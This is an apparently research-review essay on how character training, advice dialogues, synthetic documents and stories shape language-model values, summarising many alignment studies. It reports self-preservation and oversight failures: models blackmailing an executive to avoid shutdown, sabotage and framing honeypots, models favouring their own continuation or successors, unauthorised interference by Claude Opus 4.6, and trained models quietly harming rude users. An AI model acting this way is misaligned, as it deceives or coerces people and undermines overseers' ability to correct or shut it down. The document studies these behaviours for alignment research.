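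On average, models also became more willing to approve a copy of themselves that served no purpose. The approval rate rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% for the four self-conceptions that allow several selves at once. The increase came from four of the five models, which had approved such copies at most 3% of the time. Gemma's rate fell from 69% to 12% or less.

In another scenario, the models chose the training data for a successor from several groups of demonstrations, each with its own definition of the self. They could leave the shares equal or raise one group to half of the data. Between 67% and 88% of the time, depending on the self-conception, they raised the group that matched their own. When asked how the successor should see itself, untrained models chose 96% of the time to make it a separate individual that takes instructions from the operator. Models that identified with their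 family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time. The scenario leaves this choice to the model and contains no instruction against a continuation, although Hao and Ho describe choosing one as going against the operator's instruction.

Recitation does not explain these results, because a model that could only repeat its definition would have no reason to decide differently about shutdowns and successors. However, every scenario was about the model itself and the models reasoned before answering, so they could have recalled the definition and worked out what follows from it. The preference for not ending could come from what they had learned before, since filtering the dialogues does not remove it from the model. The study supports the claim that self-descriptions affect a model's decisions about itself, but leaves open whether they matter when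 nothing in the conversation brings the subject up. All the decisions were hypothetical, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

### From a late bus to factual questions

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave in tasks unrelated to the self. Their training data showed a character's reactions without describing the character. For each of six beliefs, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who holds that belief. The beliefs were being incapable, worthless or unlovable, and the three opposites. Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

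The researchers then gave the trained models factual questions, with "I don't know" as one of the options. Without that option, the "incapable" and "capable" versions answered about the same number correctly. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" version was about three to six times as likely as the "capable" one to pick "I don't know". The training data contained no factual questions, so the models could not have been reciting answers from it. Some of this effect came from general negativity, at least in Gemma. There, the other two negative beliefs also raised the rate of "I don't know" by 6 to 7 points, compared with 12 for "incapable".

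Wu and colleagues also trained models on the same sentences in four formats and measured how far each belief spread to kinds of statements that were not in the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The models learned to predict the sentences about equally well in all four formats, so memorization of the wording is unlikely to explain the differences.

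Sam's thoughts spread further than the first-person thought record, which suggests that the word "I" matters less than whether the model is speaking as itself. If this carries over to character training, conversations in character may have a larger effect than diary entries about the character, but nobody has compared the two. Half of the effect remained even with the worksheet, so a model can pick up a belief from text it has no reason to take as its own.

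Part of the spread seems to have a simpler explanation. When Wu and colleagues corrected for how likely each statement was after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the shift was therefore a general tendency to favor certain kinds of sentences regardless of context. That tendency resembles recitation, but it does not explain the answers to factual questions.

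Acting out a character in the first person can change a model's behavior well outside the training data. There is less evidence that describing a character does the same, because Hao and Ho tested only the model's decisions about itself, and Maiya and colleagues combined descriptions with conversations in models that already had the character. A direct test would train an ordinary assistant only on biographies and diary entries of a candid one, then have users show it weak poems without asking about its character. If it still praised the poems while describing itself as candid, it would have learned to repeat the description without acting on it.

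## Advice conversations that explain the reasons for good conduct

Conversations can add to self-descriptions of a model's character by showing why the character acts as it does. Suppose an assistant that runs a laboratory's computers could avoid being replaced by altering a rival system's error log. A training example might show it leaving the log alone and explaining that its managers would otherwise choose between the systems on false information. If the example only showed it leaving the log alone and finishing its work, its restraint could equally reflect honesty, fear of getting caught or a failure to notice the opportunity. Those motives would lead to different behavior in a new situation.

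### The blackmail test

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, Alex has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is moving away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle plans to shut it down at 5 p.m., and that Kyle is having an affair. Anthropic deliberately blocked the honest ways to resolve the situation. For example, colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, and nobody could reach the chief executive in time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and most of the 16 models tested did so at least occasionally. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

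A honeypot is a scenario that gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of honeypot, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average, and the researchers tried to lower this rate with different training data.

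### Showing the model declining

They first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the test, and an LLM judge kept only the transcripts in which the assistant declined the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well. In a related result, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on adversarial tool-use transcripts made it more likely to leak information, and that removing the harmful actions from those transcripts did not meaningfully help.

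Kutasov and colleagues then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they removed before training. The most effective instruction was to admit uncertainty, act transparently, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. With about the same amount of data, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%. Some of these datasets differed in size, but repeating part of the comparison with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results.

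The report excerpts two answers. In the answer written under the instruction, the assistant lists its ethical obligations, notes that changing performance data would falsify records, and looks for proper channels to raise the problem. In the answer written without it, the assistant dwells on a rival system's safety failures, then declines to sabotage that system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". Answers written without the instruction could therefore also contain reasons, though they gave less attention to ethics.

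All of this data resembled the test, so a model could do well by learning to recognize honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers therefore tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In this "difficult advice" dataset, the user asks for help with a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot data, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. The model must have learned from the visible answers, because none of these datasets contained hidden reasoning.

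### How Claude wrote the advice

The pipeline had six steps, shown here with an invented dilemma:

1. **Divide the constitution.** Claude breaks it into parts that separate conversations can address. One part concerns honesty.
2. **Invent a situation.** A food bank's shelves are empty, and its only money is $4,000 from a grant for freezers. A supplier offers to list groceries on the invoice as freezer repairs.
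3. **Draft the user's message.** It begins, "Hello, I'm Daniel, operations manager of a food bank serving 300 families," and continues with three tidy paragraphs of background.
4. **Rewrite the message.** It now reads, "shelves are empty, 4k left in the freezer grant. supplier says he can bill food as repairs. how do i word the order".
5. **Draft an answer.** Claude writes it under an added instruction to follow the constitution. It advises against the false invoice because it would break the grant's terms and could cost the food bank future funding.
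6. **Rewrite the answer.** A new instance of Claude reads the conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution. It keeps the advice but explains that the funder is entitled to decide how its money is spent, and that a false invoice takes this decision away. It adds that the funder may well agree to an emergency change, and drafts a short email asking for one that day.

Kutasov and colleagues then removed steps from the pipeline one at a time to see which ones mattered. When they skipped rewriting the user's message, the trained model misbehaved 2% of the time, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. When they skipped rewriting the answer, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, only slightly less than before this training.

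A finished conversation the researchers picked at random contains little moralizing. A security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure because operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should make that decision. It then suggests approval rules that depend on how serious and reversible an action is, and asks whether the grid has fixed the causes of an earlier automated outage. The ethical lesson is that the people accountable for important decisions should keep control of them.

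That lesson also applies to an AI facing shutdown. In the report's example of blackmail before this training, the model recognized an "ethical gray area" but put its goal first. In the example from afterward, it considered five options and accepted that "I'm being decommissioned through a legitimate company process." It had learned from advice to other people and applied similar considerations to its own situation.

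### A model that keeps explaining its motives

Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the first Claude models to receive character training, often explains its motives without being asked. The blogger Fiora suggested that this habit helped make it well behaved. When training rewards a good answer that also states a good motive, it may strengthen the motive along with the answer.

In *Character training induces motivation clarification*, Oliver Daniels tested where the habit might come from. He applied the preference stage of Maiya and colleagues' method to GPT-4.1, using 350 samples and the constitution for their protective persona.

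Daniels then used a test in which the model believes that its developer is training it to obey every request. An LLM judge checked the model's private notes for unprompted explanations of the model's own good motives, such as "not out of ego, but genuine love", and found them in 100% of the notes. The rates for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were close to 100%, and those for the other models were much lower.

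GPT-4.1 may have picked up this habit from its training examples, many of which discussed motives. Daniels used only questions aimed at particular traits, such as whether the assistant would sacrifice itself to protect humanity, and the constitution contained statements such as "I prioritize the good of humanity over my own interests." In a follow-up, he found that the explanations were especially common in answers to questions about four traits of this kind. Daniels also warns that the model seemed overfitted, meaning it had learned its examples too closely, and that he had tried only one model and one constitution.

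The experiment also doesn't show that explaining motives improves conduct. The trained model refused every harmful request in the evaluation, but its constitution also included an instruction to avoid harm, which could explain the refusals. Its explanations could also be absurd, as when it called a request for help with cheating on a test "a moment of extreme moral gravity".

Fiora's *Load bearing sincerity* uses this remark as an example of what developers should not reward. Fiora argues that a model infers what kind of person would write a text, and that training strengthens the motives it infers. On this view, an overdramatic explanation could teach a model to perform virtue rather than care about the user. This is a plausible explanation of why stated reasons might help and badly written ones might not, but neither post tests it directly.

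### Do reasons explain the improvement?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their honeypot experiments show that good actions alone are weak training data, since a model trained on transcripts in which the assistant always declined to misbehave still did so 15% of the time. It is harder to show that the reasons made the better datasets work.

Better answers in general could explain much of the result. The extra instruction asked for honesty, deference to humans and careful thought, so it changed which values the answers expressed as well as how fully they explained them. The drafts are an even bigger problem for the simple claim that explanations help. They probably contained reasons already, since advice normally does and Claude wrote them under an instruction to follow the constitution, yet training on them without the final rewrite hardly helped. That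 rewrite may have added reasons, replaced poor ones or made the advice more useful. Kutasov and colleagues print a finished answer but not its draft, so readers cannot tell which. Their results fit better with the claim that *good* reasons matter than with the claim that any explanation will do.

Variety is another possible explanation. The advice conversations covered many subjects, whereas the honeypot transcripts all had similar plots. Rewriting the users' messages, partly to remove repeated patterns, made little difference, but the original messages already covered many subjects. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare advice with and without reasons across the same range of subjects.

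The advice conversations had a different format from the test, so the advice model could not simply have learned to spot honeypots. This might explain why it also did well in the broader audit. But the pipeline began by telling Claude which behavior worried the researchers (taking extreme action to advance its own interests) and asking for relevant principles, so the conversations still taught principles chosen with that behavior in mind.

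In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran more controlled experiments on small models. In the simplest, they trained a model on 150 math problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training solution began with a first-person statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the rate rose to 94.5%.

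The sentence states a rule without saying why anyone should follow it, so this result is not strong support for giving reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy also replaced it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, and they could not explain why. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 44.5%. Without these controls, they might have credited the rule's content with the whole 84-point gain, although an irrelevant sentence could produce 52 points of it. Kutasov and colleagues report no similar control for their honeypot or advice data.

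De la Fuente and Conmy trained models on answers about animal welfare that gave the same recommendations for different reasons. Asked whether to kill a harmless spider, one answer recommended moving it outside because spiders might have morally relevant experiences, while another recommended this to avoid a mess. Models trained on the moral reasons later expressed more concern for animals when answering new questions. However, the judge scored how much concern an answer expressed, so a model could score well by repeating the kind of reason it had learned. The experiment shows that training on reasons affects what a model later says, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do.

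They also trained a model to value its own continued operation, then tested it in 36 simulated conversations about matters such as shutdown and replacement. It argued for its survival most strongly after training on answers that gave explicit first-person reasons. In one conversation, set at a university help desk, it kept recommending its own continued use even though the user had repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The comparison answers also contained practical arguments for keeping the system, so the test did not compare giving reasons with giving none. Still, the result suggests that explanations can spread bad traits as well as good ones.

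Evidence from other training methods is mixed. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticize and revise their answers against whatever principles a prompt supplied. This worked better than standard Constitutional AI training, but the models also criticized and revised their answers whenever they were used. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) found that rewarding a 27-billion-parameter model for moral reasoning protected it from corrupting instructions no better than rewarding it for moral actions.

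### Costs and limits

Reasons written by another model can make the trained model less capable. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model on answers rewritten by GPT-4.1 and, in a separate version, on answers the Qwen model had rewritten itself. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the traits more strongly but lowered the model's score more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

They found a way to avoid most of this damage in a larger Qwen model. They trained it on nearly 10,000 answers and reasoning traces in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence to many subjects. Misconduct in simulations involving murder and data theft fell from at least 40% to under 3%, but the GPQA score fell from 70% to 48%. When they mixed about 3,000 of the Qwen model's own answers to unrelated questions into the training data, the score was 69% and misconduct was 4%. Training on such answers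 afterwards instead also restored the score, but most of the misconduct returned.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they note that other developers' models may respond differently. They say they do not fully understand why their methods work, and they do not expect this training to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

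Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence of a better character, because Anthropic trained both directly on similar scenarios. Later models did not have that training, but they still misbehave in other tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. The model interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time.

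## Stories and documents about how an AI behaves

A training conversation shows only what an assistant says and does. A story can also describe what the assistant noticed and considered. An article can state a general fact about the assistant, such as that it accepts being shut down, which many conversations could only suggest. Synthetic documents are texts like these that a model writes for use in training and that aren't formatted as chats. Developers often add them in midtraining, a stage after most of pretraining and before the chat examples of post-training.

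Descriptions leave things out too. An article about honesty doesn't show how an honest assistant words its reply to someone who is proud of a weak poem. A model may learn to recite the article without acting on it, as with self-descriptions.

### Writing about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues, who created the advice conversations, also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution. They wanted the documents to read like internet texts from a world where people knew and discussed the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred kinds of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI. It then drafted several documents for each of several thousand subtypes, and a new instance of Claude reviewed and rewrote the drafts.

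The instructions ruled out invented facts about the wider world. They also ruled out common names such as Chen and Sarah, to avoid repetition. Some documents could criticize the constitution, but any quotation from Claude had to fit the constitution. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

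For the first set of stories, the researchers gave a base model the constitution, followed by a note introducing a story that Claude had supposedly written about a superintelligent AI. The base model then wrote the story. A later set of about 12,000 stories showed AIs with good "mental health". The narration described, for example, how an AI stayed calm in a difficult conversation or handled self-criticism.

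### The same content as documents and as chats

To compare documents with chats as training data, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude invent a user question for each document, with a lightly reworded version of the document as the answer. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the chats. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

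Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents because it learned most of its facts that way. A chat in which the assistant states a new fact could teach the model that fact, but it could also teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked. They did not test this explanation.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar split in Gemini 3 Flash. Document training taught the model to name the intended traits much better than chat training did, but the first models that could name the traits did not reliably show them in conversation. Chat training improved behavior on all of the team's safety tests, and document training improved it on most. The team spent many weeks on document training without a positive result, and the model often became much less capable.

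The evidence favors documents for teaching a model what its character is supposed to be, and conversations for getting it to act that way.

### Blackmail after training on documents

The best mix of constitution documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate in Anthropic's test from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the chat training that followed was general. The rate was still falling when the researchers reached 350 million tokens of documents. Adding the stories about mental health to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. However, Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological skills in those stories mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

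One hypothesis is that when chat training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. On this view, a model in the blackmail test continues the emails as if they were a thriller and has the AI behave as it would in science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that chat training had improved the character called Claude more than the model's general picture of AIs.

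The comparison model in these experiments had no document stage, so the drop in blackmail could have come from the constitution's content or just from more text about AI and ethics. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, has a better control. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well, another on 230,000 in which they behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

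The models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In chat tests, the models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the model trained on none, and they scored about the same as each other on most tests. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly make misalignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AIs in them behave. Blackmail was one of two chat tests on which the documents' content clearly mattered, and the model trained on good behavior did better on it. This agrees with Anthropic's result but suggests that blackmail may be an unusually favorable test.

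Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning. Small Claude models trained on constitution documents kept their advantage throughout, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, chats and reinforcement learning to teach an open model a constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. It learned to do so more slowly than the original model, but ended up answering about as many.

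Another weakness is that models' answers about their values scored differently depending on whether the researchers asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". This was true even for Claude Opus 4.5, and even after chat training on answers that fitted the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model does not yet fully identify with the Claude persona. It may have learned about Claude partly as it would learn about anyone else.

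### Choosing among characters

Why would text about other characters change an assistant at all? Marks and colleagues offer an explanation in their persona selection model, which is a theory and not a piece of software. In pretraining, a network learns to produce many characters, and this leaves it with various hypotheses about what the assistant in a chat is like. Each post-training example then serves as evidence. If an example consists of a message $x$ and an answer $y$, a hypothesis gains weight when that kind of character would be likely to give that answer:

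$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(\text{persona})\times P(y\mid x,\text{persona})$$

The result is still a range of possible characters, and each new conversation narrows that range further. Marks and colleagues therefore do not claim that an assistant is one coherent persona in every context, or that a model always stays in character.

Suppose science fiction has led a model to put the odds at three to one that an AI facing shutdown would resort to blackmail. Training the model on a million examples of an AI fixing a user's spreadsheet formula wouldn't change those odds, because an AI that would blackmail someone is just as likely to fix the formula as one that wouldn't. Stories in which AIs accept being shut down can change the odds directly.

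Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training included no demonstrations of this. In another case, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a common motive in stories about AI takeover. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

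Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. They think this matters most for traits that human characters rarely need, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a study they cite, adding descriptions of good or bad AI behavior to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave correspondingly better or worse. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites the broader theory as a reason for training the company's model to keep a stable identity as an assistant.

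A model that treats its training text as evidence might also draw conclusions about who wrote the text. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that a capable model could recognize the stories as fabricated and come to mistrust its makers. One reply in the discussion of that work is that developers can openly label the stories as synthetic. The reply also cites a study in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned from the document. Labeling is easy for fiction but harder for an imitation blog post, which is supposed to look as if it came from the web. The warning is speculation about future models, and neither side offers an experiment on mistrust.

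### Stories about people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an assistant picks up traits from fictional humans. The researchers had a model write a dialogue between two people, usually one asking for help and one giving it, and then add narration around the dialogue. Each training example was a chat in which a user asked for a story and the assistant replied with one of these stories.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, the person asking for help insulted the helper, who stayed friendly but began to give subtly harmful advice. In the rest, everyone stayed polite and the helper gave good advice. They then tested the assistant in ordinary conversations on new subjects. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who turned rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. When the training data contained only polite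 stories, the rate for rude users was 0.9%.

In one test, a user asked about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. The assistant gave safe advice at first, but after the user insulted it, it recommended bypassing the breaker. The stories covered other situations, so the assistant cannot have copied this response from them. It had learned a more general pattern of quietly harming people who are rude.

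A second experiment kept the trait out of the dialogue. The helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets and comforted people in distress, and only the narration hinted at which task they preferred. In one story, a helper's fingers paused "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous". Two LLM judges removed any story that stated the preference outright. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on 4,000 of these stories and then had it choose between tasks.

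| Attitude suggested by the narration | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% |
| Likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories contained no logic puzzles or comforting media, so the model seems to have inferred a broader taste for analytical work. The effect was much weaker for the helpers who disliked spreadsheets.

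The researchers also tested which characters influence the trained assistant most. In one dataset, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers trained other models with the two animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn. When a user told the trained assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive characters' habit. The model had learned both habits, and the persona it was producing determined which one appeared.

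*Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect, and it extends to resemblances that nobody trained for. In another dataset, the researchers filled in the university named on each helper's cup, clothes or diploma after the stories were finished, so the helpers differed only in that name. GPT-4.1 picked up a habit from helpers linked to universities such as Harvard and MIT 49.6% of the time, and from those linked to less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time, possibly because the assistant is an expert on many technical subjects and so resembles the first group more.

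### Do these stories contradict the theory?

*Story Imprinting* gives two reasons why its results may conflict with the persona selection model. First, a third-person story about an office worker is not direct evidence about the assistant, so under that model it should not affect which persona the assistant has. Second, pretraining data is unlikely to contain a type of person who brings up bees when told not to do something, so post-training probably had no such persona to select.

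The paper proposes that the model carries behavior over from stories by matching internal states. When it trains on a story in which someone insults a helpful adviser, it enters a certain state and learns to continue with bad advice. When a user insults the assistant, the model enters a state similar enough that it would give bad advice there too.

The results contradict a strict version of the theory, in which post-training can only pick from a fixed set of characters. But Marks and colleagues propose a looser version, in which post-training also refines the assistant. Their advice to write stories about admirable AIs assumes that text about someone else can influence the assistant. A model could learn from the stories that helpful people mention bees, then apply this to the assistant as another helpful person. Matching internal states may simply be how a network does this.

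In a preliminary finding, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans. This is harder to reconcile with the theory. Marks and colleagues expect an assistant to draw on fictional AIs in particular, because it learns early in post-training that it is an AI. If the finding holds up, a developer choosing characters for training stories should care more about whether they behave like the assistant than whether they are machines.

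Unlike in ordinary midtraining, the models in these experiments trained on little except stories, and in most experiments the stories appeared as the assistant's turns in a chat. The affinity effect doesn't require the chat format, since it also appeared in a base model that trained on the bare stories. But the stories had substantially less influence when the researchers mixed them with text like that used in pretraining.

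### The charter and the cheapest crew

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well a motive learned from documents holds up. They invented a sea where AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. A charter, which never mentions price, tells the clerks to choose by qualifications and then by fairness, so that a qualified crew with fewer runs that year goes first. A clerk who cares only about profit instead picks the cheapest crew.

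The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. After some general chat training, they trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive was behind the choices. In new cases where the charter and the lowest price conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

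Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, replacing 2% of the profit-seeking model's examples with ones that favored the charter lowered its rate of choosing profit from 92% to 46%.

In chat, the two charter models knew the rules equally well and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit. Someone who only asked the second model about its principles would have missed the change.

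The persona selection model can explain why so few examples had such a large effect. The other 98% were equally likely from both kinds of clerk, so they were not evidence for either. If each of the 164 was even 1.2 times as likely from a profit-seeker, together they would multiply the odds of a profit-seeker by $1.2^{164}$, or roughly ten trillion. Real training does not follow this arithmetic exactly, as the profit-seeking model's smaller change shows. The theory allows for different behavior in different contexts, but it does not predict that a model would keep endorsing the charter while ignoring it in its choices.

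Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that later examples leave out. This time every example followed the charter, but the examples covered only five of its seven rules. The figures show how often models followed the other two.

| Model | After unrelated documents | After charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Both models fully followed the five demonstrated rules, with or without the charter documents. The gains on the other two rules shrank when the researchers replaced worked cases of those rules in the documents with general descriptions of clerks following them. Some of the apparent learning from description is therefore learning from examples in the documents.

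In a second setting, the researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons. Models trained on documents about the language saw examples of only some of its rules. The more of these examples they saw, the less often they followed the other rules.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the method of later training. They raised the rate at which a Gemma 4 model followed the charter by 34 points with supervised examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it often used the charter to narrow the choice, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. They ran most conditions only once, and assigning crews is much simpler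 than most of what an assistant does.

### Starting in pretraining

In all these experiments, the new text came after most or all of pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tests whether it is better to add it from the start. The researchers added first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set of 500 billion tokens. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. A special marker introduced each reflection and, later, the assistant's answers in chats.

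One model with three billion parameters was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in midtraining. Both then had the same chat training. On a test of two-choice moral dilemmas, the early model chose the risky option about 19 points less often than the late one, which did no better than a model trained without reflections. In a smaller pair of models with less pretraining, the gap was about 4 points. The early model also gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while the late one favored learning and creativity.

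The late model resisted attempts to trick it into answering harmful requests at least as well as the early one. The early model's advantage on the moral dilemmas depended on chat training in which the assistant spoke in the same reflective style. When that training used ordinary answers to the same prompts, the values from pretraining hardly showed in the assistant's choices. The researchers call the assistant's attachment to the earlier persona "persona binding". A similar binding may have been incomplete in the Claude models that gave different answers about "Claude" and "you".

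Later training on chemistry texts weakened all the models' values, though the early ones kept their lead. Mixing in one of the original safety examples for every twenty chemistry texts prevented most of the damage. The researchers have not yet tested whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* concludes that its results support the persona selection model and that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining. The first claim is reasonable, because the same chat training produced different assistants depending on their earlier training. The second goes too far, because the experiments covered only small models and one kind of chat training. The researchers also measured values by the probability a model gave to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

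### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Model-written text | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Anthropic's small and medium-sized models | Up to 350 million tokens on the constitution, including stories | General chats | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| OpenAI | Similar in size to o4-mini | 340 million tokens on AIs behaving well | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | No significant gain on agent tests |
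| Baines and colleagues | About 110 billion parameters | 190 million tokens on an invented charter | Assignments, 2% favoring profit | Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion tokens of reflections | Chats in a matching style | About 18 points fewer risky choices than with no reflections |

Scale alone does not explain the pattern, since OpenAI and Anthropic used similar amounts of text and got different results. Baines and colleagues tried up to a billion tokens and found that a few conflicting examples had more influence than large changes in the number of documents. Scale might still matter for timing, since the advantage of starting early grew with model size and the length of pretraining.

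The training that followed the documents explains more. Kutasov and colleagues used general chats or rewards for harmless behavior, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used chats written to match the documents. Baines and colleagues added examples that contradicted the documents. Documents seem to help when later training is consistent with them or doesn't cover the same behavior, and to lose their effect when it contradicts them. This matters because a developer may accidentally reward bad behavior, for example when a model can pass a coding task by cheating.

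OpenAI's later training did not deliberately contradict the documents, so its weak result needs another explanation. That training also included no safety training to reinforce the documents. In addition, OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs in general, while Anthropic's described Claude and its constitution, which may have made it easier for the model to connect them with the assistant.

The tests also required different kinds of knowledge. A model trained on millions of books already represents what blackmail is and why people condemn it, so documents only have to connect this knowledge with the assistant. Every detail of Baines and colleagues' charter was new, so the model could not have learned from pretraining that, when two crews are otherwise tied, the one with more recorded deferrals goes first.

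## Long generated dialogues and the loss of character over many turns

Many of the examples and tests described so far consist of one question and one answer, but a conversation with an assistant can run to dozens of turns. Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance of leaving its character in each turn. A test that used only opening messages would find it in character 98% of the time. If the chances are independent, the probability that it stays in character for 30 turns is

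$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

If a model with this failure rate generated 10,000 training dialogues of this length, about 4,500 would contain at least one out-of-character answer, and a model trained on them would learn from those answers too.

Treating turns as independent is a simplification, partly because some topics are riskier than others. If half of all conversations carried no risk and the other half carried a 4% risk per turn, the average risk per turn would still start at 2%, but 65% of all conversations would stay in character to the end, including only 29% of the risky half. A lapse can also make the next one more likely, since the model reads its own earlier answers, though an assistant can also recover.

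General answer quality also tends to be lower in long conversations than in short ones. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers at the end of a conversation with their answers to the same requests asked alone. An LLM judge preferred the standalone answers for nine of the ten models.

### Drift and what resembles it

Persona drift is a gradual departure from the intended character over a long conversation. In a simulated conversation from *The Assistant Axis*, a user confided in Qwen 3 32B about a traumatic experience. Qwen offered to listen without judgment, as a kind assistant might. After the user declared that they would never talk to anyone else, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". The drift is hard to notice because each reply is only slightly more possessive than the last.

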